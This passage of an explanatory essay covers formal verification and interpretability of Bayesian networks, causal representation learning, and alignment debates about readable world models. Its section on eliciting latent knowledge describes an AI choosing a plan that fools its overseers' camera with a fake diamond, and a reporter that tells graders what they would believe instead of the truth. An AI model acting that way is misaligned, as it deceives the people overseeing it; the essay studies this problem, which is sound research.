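The program can also check whether the protected attribute ever changes a decision. After merging, a question stays in the diagram only if its answer changes the decision for at least one applicant. Question 3, which asks about the applicant's group, remains, so the classifier fails the check. The path to that question gives an example. Of two applicants who passed the exam with poor grades, the university admits the one in group A and rejects the one in group B.

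If the university raises its threshold to 70%, it admits only applicants who passed the exam and have good grades. Question 3 disappears, so the program has proved that group never changes a decision. But the network's probabilities still depend on group, so the university could not rely on this proof if it used them to rank applicants for scholarships. The check would also miss a proxy, such as the area in the loan example.

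One of the main problems with learned networks is that the direction of some arrows can remain undecided. An auditor can still check a network's decisions this way, because Markov equivalent graphs fitted to the same records lead to the same decisions.

### Larger classifiers

Shih and colleagues also compiled a naive Bayes classifier that predicts the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes into a diagram. There are 65,536 possible voting records, but the diagram needed only 630 nodes. For one Republican, the program found 30 sufficient reasons, and even the shortest two involved nine votes each. These explanations are exact but not easy for a person to take in.

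Compiling can be slow. Shih and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even for naive Bayes, although their diagrams for n yes-or-no inputs need at most roughly 2^(n/2) nodes. For 40 inputs, that is about a million nodes, compared with about a trillion possible input combinations.

Zhang and Darwiche recently made compiling much faster for general networks. Their method uses the jointree to recognise when some of the inputs already settle the decision, so it can skip the rest. With four hours allowed for each of 554 problems with 13 to 30 inputs, it solved 492, compared with 166 for the previous method. One problem with 22 inputs had more than four million input combinations, but the compiled result had only 2,453 nodes and took 30 seconds. The result is a logical formula rather than a flow chart, and a program can efficiently use it to find the reasons for a decision. The method also works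 when there are more than two possible decisions, so a doctor could ask which changes in a patient's results would have led to one diagnosis instead of another.

*A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski, 2024) translates the diagram into a logical formula for a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make such a formula true. The user states a rule, and the solver looks for a case that breaks it. If it proves there is none, the rule always holds. For the university, with its original threshold of 50%, the rule "admit everyone who passed the exam and has good grades" holds. For the rule "admit everyone who passed the exam", the solver would return the applicant from group B with poor grades as a counterexample.

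They also check whether a decision moves in only one direction as an input rises. If a bank's model approves loans for people with low and high credit scores but rejects those in between, the solver will find the reversal. A check like this could have revealed that the pneumonia model treated asthma as protective, but only if someone had thought to ask about asthma, whereas a person who reads the model can notice a problem that nobody was looking for.

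### How hard are these questions for other models?

In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues compared how hard it is to answer such questions for models with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "easy" means that the time needed to answer grows only polynomially with the size of the model, and "hard" means that no known method is fast in every case.

| Question | Decision trees and diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
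|---|---|---|---|
| Do these values guarantee the decision? | easy | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest set of values that guarantees it? | hard | easy | harder still |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | easy | easy | hard |
| How many ways of filling in the missing values lead to approval? | easy | hard | hard |

No type of model is easiest for every question. A program can easily find a sufficient reason for a tree's decision by removing values one at a time and checking whether the rest still guarantee it. But this reason may not be the shortest, and finding the shortest is hard even for trees.

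Naive Bayes with yes-or-no inputs is a linear model, because each input adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. A program can find its sufficient reasons without compiling it, by assuming the least favourable value for each input that a reason leaves out. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) cites a 2020 method that explains naive Bayes classifiers in polynomial time.

A compiled network has the advantages in the first column, but "easy" is relative to the size of the diagram, which may be enormous. An uncompiled Bayesian network with high treewidth can be harder to check than a neural network, because exact inference may be too slow to produce even one decision, while a neural network produces each decision quickly. The theoretical advantage therefore applies only to Bayesian networks that are simple enough to compile.

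These results describe the worst case. Solvers can prove some properties of particular neural networks, and they may fail on a decision diagram too large to fit in memory.

### What safety engineers would still need

A proof about a network shows what the network does, but not whether its tables are right. In the university example, the applicant from group B with poor grades had a 47% chance of graduating. If 17% of non-graduates had passed the exam instead of 20%, this applicant's chance would rise to 51%, so the university would admit everyone who passes, and group would no longer affect the decision. If the 20% came from 100 students, its standard error is four percentage points, so the network could easily pass or fail the check by luck. Engineers would need to repeat the check over the range of tables and graphs that the data support.

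They would also need evidence about everything around the network. Douthwaite (2018), in *The Assurance of Bayesian Networks for Mission Critical Systems*, argues that the usual software assurance methods would miss many ways a system based on a Bayesian network could become dangerous. Ordinary software follows rules that engineers can compare with a specification, whereas a learned network also depends on its data. Douthwaite therefore sets separate objectives for the data, the model and the computation. He also uses sensitivity analysis, which measures how much changing a table entry changes the output, to identify the variables that need the most careful checking.

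At the time, Douthwaite found no published case of such a system in a directly safety-critical role, although people had used Bayesian networks for medical diagnosis and autonomous vehicle navigation. Readable arrows and formal proofs would help justify using one in that role, but its engineers would also have to show that the sensors or staff supply correct inputs, that the software calculates the probabilities accurately, and that someone will notice when conditions differ from those in the training data.

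Specifying those conditions is also a problem. An autonomous vehicle, for example, may be safe only on certain roads and in certain weather. Engineers could describe such combinations with another Bayesian network and use it to generate tests. But *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) concludes that these networks are manageable only when small and scale too poorly to cover complex operating conditions.

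## Does a network stay transparent when it is large and its variables have no names?

People can still read a Bayesian network with thousands of variables one part at a time if they know what each variable stands for. Without names, they have to guess what the variables mean even in a small network, and a huge one may be as hard to understand as a neural network. In his 2013 essay for MIRI, Muehlhauser warned about networks with hundreds of nodes that don't correspond to human concepts. He also asked whether the usual ranking of methods by transparency would hold at larger sizes. A set of 200 logical rules might be clearer than a network of 200 nodes, but that might change with 100,000 of each.

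### More nodes, all with names

Suppose every variable in a network has two parents. A network with 200 variables has about 400 arrows, and an expert who checked one a minute would finish in a day. A network with 100,000 variables has about 200,000 arrows, which would take the same expert 417 eight-hour days. Each arrow and table entry still means what it would in a small network, so the large network keeps what Lipton called decomposability. It loses simulatability, because nobody could work through it all by hand.

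The number of paths can become unmanageable much sooner. In Pearl's pavement network, the season affects wetness by two paths, one through rain and one through the sprinkler, which together form a diamond. A chain of 20 such diamonds, each starting where the previous one ends, has only 61 variables and 80 arrows, but more than a million paths from the first variable to the last. A program can still calculate the overall effect quickly because the treewidth is only 2, but a person who wants to know how the effect comes about has to rely on a summary.

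Muehlhauser mentioned that a user can query a Bayesian network for the probability of a particular statement, which may be impossible with a set of rules. A large network might keep this advantage, but only if it has a node for the statement and its connections are simple enough for inference. A grid of 10,000 variables can already be too much for exact methods. Names also help people inspect a large network. An auditor of a huge lending network can search the names for "race" or "address" and look only at the surrounding nodes, but wouldn't know where to start if the nodes were called X1 to X100000.

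### When a program has to find the variables

The programs in earlier sections nearly always received a table with one column per variable. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that most research on causality starts this way. A camera above the pavement might produce a million pixels, with no column for rain. A graph of those pixels would mostly join neighbouring ones, and no node would mean "wet". Text has the same problem. "It poured all night" and "the gutters overflowed" both suggest rain but share no words.

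Causal representation learning tries to find the missing variables and the arrows between them. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) describes the usual set-up:

X = g(S)

X is the raw data, such as pixels, and S is a much smaller set of latent variables. The mixing function g turns S into X, and different values of S must give different values of X. The program receives only X and must infer the rest.

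Observation alone is generally not enough. Suppose a camera with two pixels records two lamps, A and B, whose brightness varies independently around an average in a bell-shaped pattern with variance 1. A program could describe the pictures with A and B, but it could also use these two variables:

T = (A + B) / √2 and U = (A − B) / √2

T and U are also independent and bell-shaped with variance 1, and anyone who knows them can calculate A and B. Both descriptions fit every picture equally well, so more pictures will not help us choose between them.

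An experiment can decide between the two descriptions. If someone holds lamp A at its average brightness, only one variable changes in the first description. In the second, T and U both change, becoming exact opposites. A program that assumes each experiment changes a single variable can therefore reject T and U.

Researchers have worked out how many such experiments are enough in several settings, usually assuming perfect interventions, which set a variable without regard to its parents. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), Chandler Squires and colleagues showed in 2023 that if the causes and the mixing function are all linear, one perfect intervention on each latent variable is enough, and in the worst case necessary. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves that without any assumption about the form of the relationships,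 two different perfect interventions on each variable are enough, or 2,000 sets of experimental data for a network with 1,000 latent variables.

Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, instead used pairs of images from before and after a random change, and nobody has to record which variable changed. They proved that such pairs are enough to identify the variables and the arrows between them under mild assumptions, and their program recovered both from simple simulated images, including some of a robot moving objects. This is useful for video, but an archive of unrelated photographs contains no such pairs.

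### Why the result has no names

Even a perfect result leaves something open. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, give the standard definition of success:

Zⱼ = ψⱼ(S_π(j)) for every j

Zⱼ is a learned variable, π is some reordering of the true variables, and ψⱼ is any function that can be undone. Learned variable 7 might therefore be the brightness of lamp A, its negative, or its cube. In a weaker form of success, the program recovers only groups of variables, and the variables in each group may still be mixed together.

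*TRACE* (2026) explains that these gaps are built into the task. If a program swaps two latent variables and adjusts the mixing function to match, the pictures stay the same. Ten variables have about 3.6 million possible orders, and the data fit all of them equally well. More data wouldn't show that variable 7 is "lamp A" either, because the data don't include names.

People have to name the variables. An experimenter who recorded which lamp they dimmed can match that lamp to the variable that changed. Someone can also alter a variable, have the program draw the new image, and see what is different. At one minute per variable, this takes ten minutes for ten variables but about eight working years for a million. It may not work if people have no word for what the variable represents.

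A network can still be useful when its variables have no names. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* also shows that the strengths of the causal influences are the same in every solution that fits the data. A program could therefore predict the effect of changing variable 7, even if nobody knows what that variable represents.

### Tests on real light

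These guarantees assume unlimited data and a mixing function of the right kind. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on a light tunnel, the same type of device that Jahn and colleagues used. The tunnel has five controls: the brightness of its red, green and blue lights, and the angles of two polarising filters. The researchers chose the settings, so they knew the true variables and the graph behind them. An ordinary program given the correct settings during training could read all five from the images, so the images contained the necessary information.

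Gamella and colleagues gave 60,000 images to a method that compares images from different interventions. They measured its success by the mean correlation between each true variable and the learned variable matched to it. The correlation was 0.89 on simulated images of the tunnel but only 0.29 on real ones, where the method also produced a very different graph each time it ran. The two sets differed mainly in the noise from real light and cameras, which the method assumes is absent.

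Another method, CITRIS, also learned which control had changed at each step. It failed on the simulated images as well as the real ones, so noise can't be the whole explanation. The remaining method compared the images with sensor readings. It recovered the three colours but not the filter angles, even though two of the sensors measured those angles almost directly.

Gamella and colleagues repeated experiments from the original papers to check that they were running the methods properly, but couldn't rule out that other training choices would have worked better. Their test is also easier than most real problems. A method that passed it might still fail on street scenes or medical scans, so the failures are more informative than a success would have been.

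Newer tests in *CausalVerse* (2025) suggest what goes wrong. They use simulated scenes, including a ball on a slope, a cylinder on a spring and light bending as it passes between materials. The table gives averages over these scenes, which did not meet every assumption the methods make. The middle column is the mean correlation between each true variable and the learned variable matched to it. The last column is R² for predicting the true variables from all the learned ones together.

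| Method | One-to-one match | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the correct answers | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Uses changes between conditions | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning (compares related images) | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Assumes few arrows | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Contrastive learning kept almost all the information but spread it across variables, much as T and U each contain half of A and half of B. This is good enough for many predictions, but a reader needs each node to stand for one thing. Contrastive learning is designed only to recover groups of variables, so the comparison is a little unfair.

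The scores themselves may mislead. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) found that every measure researchers use for this purpose fails in at least one common type of test. So far, programs have not reliably found the right variables even when there are only a few, and readable networks learned from raw pixels or text are still a long way off.

### How much do the labels do?

If names always come from people, they may account for most of a Bayesian network's apparent clarity. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued this in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) by replacing the names in Pearl's pavement network with random strings. The arrows, tables and calculations stayed the same, but the network no longer seemed easy to understand.

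The same graph could describe something else. In Wentworth's example, the season affects the temperature of his bedroom and how much he exercises, both affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects how productive he is the next day. A program would treat "sprinkler" and "exercise" the same way. Even someone who knew the anonymous graph was about the pavement couldn't tell from the arrows which node was rain and which was the sprinkler, because swapping the two leaves the graph unchanged.

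Wentworth considered the objection that a causal model is not supposed to connect its symbols to the world. He agreed, but argued that interpretability means making this connection. When researchers find a unit in a neural network that reliably responds to trees, they count it as progress because they have learned what the unit stands for. To do the same for a Bayesian network, they would have to ignore the label "tree" on a node and check whether the node tracks trees. Wentworth thought this was just as hard as interpreting a neural network, and that labels made matters worse by giving people false confidence.

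The argument is strongest for latent variables, where any name is someone's guess, and weaker for variables that people measured. In the bank's records, the column for area comes from the address on the application form. An auditor can check a few entries against a map without inspecting the network. The name "area" therefore reflects how the data were collected, and removing it would lose information. A unit in the middle of a neural network has no comparable source for a name.

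Labels on measured variables can still be wrong. Someone who trusted the heading "heart rate" in the pneumonia data would have misread the zeros. But people know what heart rates are like, so the mistake was easy to suspect. They would have had no such clue if the column had been called X12.

### Fewer parts, known rules and visible structure

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, agreed with most of Wentworth's argument but thought the title went too far. In a comment on Wentworth's post, he compared a deep learning model with a probabilistic program that does the same task using far fewer unlabelled numbers. If the program has 5 numbers and the deep learning model has 5,000, the program is obviously easier to understand. If the program has a trillion and the model has a quadrillion, the program is still technically simpler, but nobody can understand either. Reading a trillion numbers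 at one per second would take about 32,000 years.

Understanding the rules of calculation also matters. A program that uses a Bayesian network consists of the network and an inference algorithm, such as the jointree method. If researchers found that a neural network was running such an algorithm on a hidden Bayesian network, they would have learned a great deal about the neural network, even if the variables had no names. Someone who uses a Bayesian network directly has this knowledge from the start, and the algorithm leaves less room for unexpected kinds of calculation.

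How much an inference algorithm limits what a system can compute depends on the graph. A standard neural network without feedback is already a DAG in which a formula calculates each unit from its parents. If we treat it as a Bayesian network without randomness and run an inference algorithm on it, we get the neural network's usual outputs. The algorithm therefore limits what the system can compute only if something else restricts the graph, such as a low treewidth or a small number of parents. Muehlhauser also asked whether a system's type reliably predicts how transparent it is, and this example helps to answer him because it shows that the type alone predicts very little.

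A network's structure can remain readable without variable names. Suppose the loan network were X1 → X2 → X3. An auditor could still see that X1 affects X3 only through X2, calculate that the two values of X1 lead to a 16-point difference in X3, and test on new records whether X1 and X3 are independent given X2. But the auditor could not tell whether the difference was discriminatory, because X1 might be race or the colour of the envelope.

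Learned models can also have readable building blocks. For example, a program that describes a series of measurements can be restricted to parts that people chose in advance, such as a trend, a yearly cycle and a sudden break. A statistician will then understand each part of whatever combination it learns. It is difficult to choose parts that are rich enough for harder tasks, and nobody has a list of the building blocks for a speech or a mathematical insight.

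These replies carry different weight at different sizes:

| Network | Can someone follow the whole? | Can someone understand one part? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 variables with names | yes | yes |
| 5 variables without names | yes, as arithmetic | only its role in the calculation |
| 100,000 variables with names | no, but a program may answer questions about it | yes |
| Billions of variables without names | no | only its role in the calculation |

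Wentworth's argument matters even in the second row, where size is no obstacle. Byrnes's point about fewer parts favours the Bayesian network there, and probably still does with a few hundred nodes. In the last row, having a thousand times fewer parts helps little. A known inference algorithm would still help in principle, but only if it could finish running on a network that large.

### Is the world itself the problem?

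Another argument is that any model that knows enough about the world will be hard to read, whatever its type. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, responds to people who blame the large tables of numbers in neural networks for making them hard to read. In small or simple cases, researchers have worked out what such numbers do. They have found units that respond to Pokémon or to Catholicism, and have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

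On this view, larger models are harder to interpret because of what they have learned. A model that predicts human writing as well as GPT-4 did has to represent nearly everything that people write about, including things that don't exist. 1a3orn predicts that any other kind of model with the same ability would be about as hard to interpret at first. This is plausible but hard to test, because no Bayesian network or other transparent model comes close to that ability.

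In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth, who studies the theory of ideal learning, considers the hope that researchers could make intelligence safe by writing a short, elegant program for it. Wyeth thinks that a fairly short program may be possible but that what it learns will look like noise. Wyeth bases this partly on a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg about programs that predict the next digit in a sequence. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must have about that complexity itself, where the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that can produce it.

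The main idea of the proof is to take any predictor of zeros and ones and build a sequence by always choosing the digit it does not predict, so that the predictor is wrong every time. The program that builds this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and one short instruction, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence of about its own complexity, and a predictor that could learn all sequences up to a higher level of complexity must be longer.

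In a comment on Wyeth's post, Byrnes reached a similar conclusion from everyday facts. A capable system has to know that tyres are usually black, along with countless similar facts. If programmers wrote all of these into the code, it would become enormous and hard to follow. If they wrote a learning program instead, that program might be short and clear, but so was the program that trained GPT-3. Either way, the system has to store a large amount of knowledge somewhere.

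These arguments show that a very capable model must be large. Legg's theorem, though, concerns predictors that can learn every possible sequence up to some level of complexity, and a system in our world needs to learn only the patterns that occur here. A large model can also still be readable. An encyclopedia is long, yet a reader can find and check any entry. People have built very large symbolic models, such as game engines and epidemic simulations, that no individual fully understands but whose modules specialists can read. However, people divided those models into modules and named the parts, and nobody has shown that a learning program can do this for knowledge on the scale of a language model's.

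Wyeth adds that even understanding the learning program clearly would not guarantee safety. People understand the training procedure of a language model well, but they can infer little from it about what the trained model will do.

### Two networks with different variables

Unfamiliar variables can cause a lot of trouble even when every arrow is explicit, as a well-known thought experiment illustrates. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the system chooses a plan whose forecast looks good to people. It might choose a plan that lets a thief take the diamond but leaves a convincing fake, because the camera would still appear to show the diamond.

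To make the problem precise, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor makes its predictions with a Bayesian network. The owner also has a network in mind, but its variables are different. It has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's network might instead have a separate node for what is at each point in space. With one node per cubic centimetre, a room of 10 by 10 by 3 metres would need 300 million nodes, and none of them would be called "diamond".

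The owner wants a reporter, a program that answers questions from the predictor's network. An honest reporter would translate, for example by going through all the positions, finding the diamond and setting the owner's node to match. Christiano and colleagues call this the direct translator. A human simulator would instead work out what a person would conclude from the video and give that as its answer. The table shows how each reporter answers when asked whether the diamond is still in the vault.

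| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | no | yes |

The owner can train a reporter only on cases that people can judge, like those in the first two rows. Both reporters get these right, so training may produce either. Christiano and colleagues tried several ways to separate them and found a counterexample to each:

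1. People could operate the vault themselves and try to fool other people, then supply the correct answers. But a reporter could learn to reason like a very careful person who checks for every trick that people know, and would still miss tricks that no person could understand.
2. AI assistants could help people to learn more science first. But training a predictor may be a much cheaper way to gain some kinds of knowledge than explaining that knowledge to people.
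3. People could adopt the predictor's network, or the best one that a search can find, as their own. But the best network may have no nodes for diamonds or robbers, so people would not know how to use it to answer the question.

Christiano and colleagues call the last difficulty an ontology mismatch. They suggest that people who studied such a network might eventually find the correct translation, and that it might then seem obvious, but they could not describe a way to check a translation for every possible network. They chose Bayesian networks because these are simple to reason about, and they expect real AI systems to be messier. The example shows that someone can have every node, arrow and table of a model and still be unable to use it to answer a simple question, though it does not show that any existing network behaves like this.

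*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes part of the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are DAGs with extra nodes for decisions and rewards. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the most probable value under the system's own model. If a weather program's model gives sunshine a probability of 70%, "sunny" is the honest answer even if the day turns out cloudy.

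They proved two results about systems that do the best possible job of earning reward:

- If the people who grade the answers make mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every such system will give the answers that the graders believe, including the false ones.
- If the graders make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce a system that copies their judgement instead of an honest one, unless the training method has some way to prefer honesty.

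In one of their examples, a system learns to tell whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are right, they can't show whether the system has learned to find bugs or to predict what the engineer would say, because the two differ only when the code contains a bug the engineer would miss.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers use the same variables, with the same unique names. The problem can therefore arise without an ontology mismatch, and names alone do not solve it. But the theorems apply to training methods that evaluate a system only by its behaviour. If the predictor were a Bayesian network with a trustworthy node for the diamond's location, the owner could calculate that node's probability directly, without training a reporter. This is one of the best arguments for readable models, though it applies only if the nodes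 really have familiar meanings.

### A plan for a readable model of the world

Some researchers hope to get such a model by looking for structure already in the world. Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, proposes this in *Research Agenda* (2025). The goal is a powerful model of the world in a symbolic language such as Python, with no attached agent that could act on its own. Reading it would be like learning a huge program and a physics textbook together, which is hard but requires no new philosophy.

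People break complicated things into parts that are simple enough to think about, as when they explain a body in terms of organs, tissues and cells. Ruthenis takes the success of this approach as evidence that the world itself has layers. Once the state of a higher layer is known, the parts below it are roughly independent. In a Bayesian network, the higher layer would be a common parent of those parts.

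Adding a node can simplify a network. The readings of a hundred thermometers in a room rise and fall together, so a network of the thermometers alone might need an arrow between every pair, or 4,950 arrows. If a program adds a node for the room's temperature, the readings become independent given that node, and 100 arrows are enough. People also have a word for what the new node represents. Ruthenis expects that a program searching for the shortest complete description of a large, varied dataset would find many such nodes.

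The shortest description might use concepts that nobody knows yet. Ruthenis proposes measuring length in a language that people can read. The program would then have to define each new concept from familiar ones, and the shortest definition should be a chain of simple steps that a person can follow. A neural network would be a long definition, because the program would have to list all its numbers.

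Earlier attempts to learn symbolic models directly mostly failed, because the number of possible structures is too large to search. Ruthenis accepts this and requires only that the result be symbolic, however the program finds it. The plan divides the remaining work into three problems:

- finding the higher-level variable behind a given set of low-level ones, like the temperature behind the thermometers
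- recognising the same thing when it appears in different data, as when a person walks across a picture and occupies different pixels
- sorting raw data into sets in which a fixed structure repeats, so that there is something to learn from

Ruthenis considers the theory for the first problem well developed, has only informal ideas about the second, and has barely started on the third. The third problem arises because the first two depend on each other. A program needs many examples to learn what a person looks like, but it has to know this before it can recognise people in new data. Ruthenis nevertheless estimated that the work could take three to five years.

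One reader of the post objected that a model needs goals to decide what to learn, because it could learn endless details about things like the wrinkles in shirts. Ruthenis replied that people could choose the data and steer the model. Another reader warned that an accurate model of the world must include people and other agents, and that a simulated agent might try to influence whoever uses the model. Ruthenis takes this risk seriously and suggests leaving agents out by modelling only physics or biology. That would make the model safer but less useful for questions about society.

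A researcher who studies how to learn programs from examples objected that the plan would need a revolution in that field and that its advantage over existing work was unclear. Ruthenis answered that tools from another field sometimes make a hard problem easy, but gave the detailed reasons for optimism only in private. Ruthenis also thinks that powerful compression methods could be dangerous and should not be published. Keeping this private may be sensible, but outsiders then can't judge the most important part of the plan.

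Wyeth's point about noise creates another difficulty. The shortest possible description contains no repetition, and the shortest version of a program is often the hardest to read. Ruthenis expects some of this and hopes to fix it with practical adjustments. But those adjustments would reward readability separately, which weakens the claim that compression produces it automatically. A reasonable test of the claim would be to have a program compress the light tunnel's images without help, then check whether people recognised five variables in the result as three colours and two angles.
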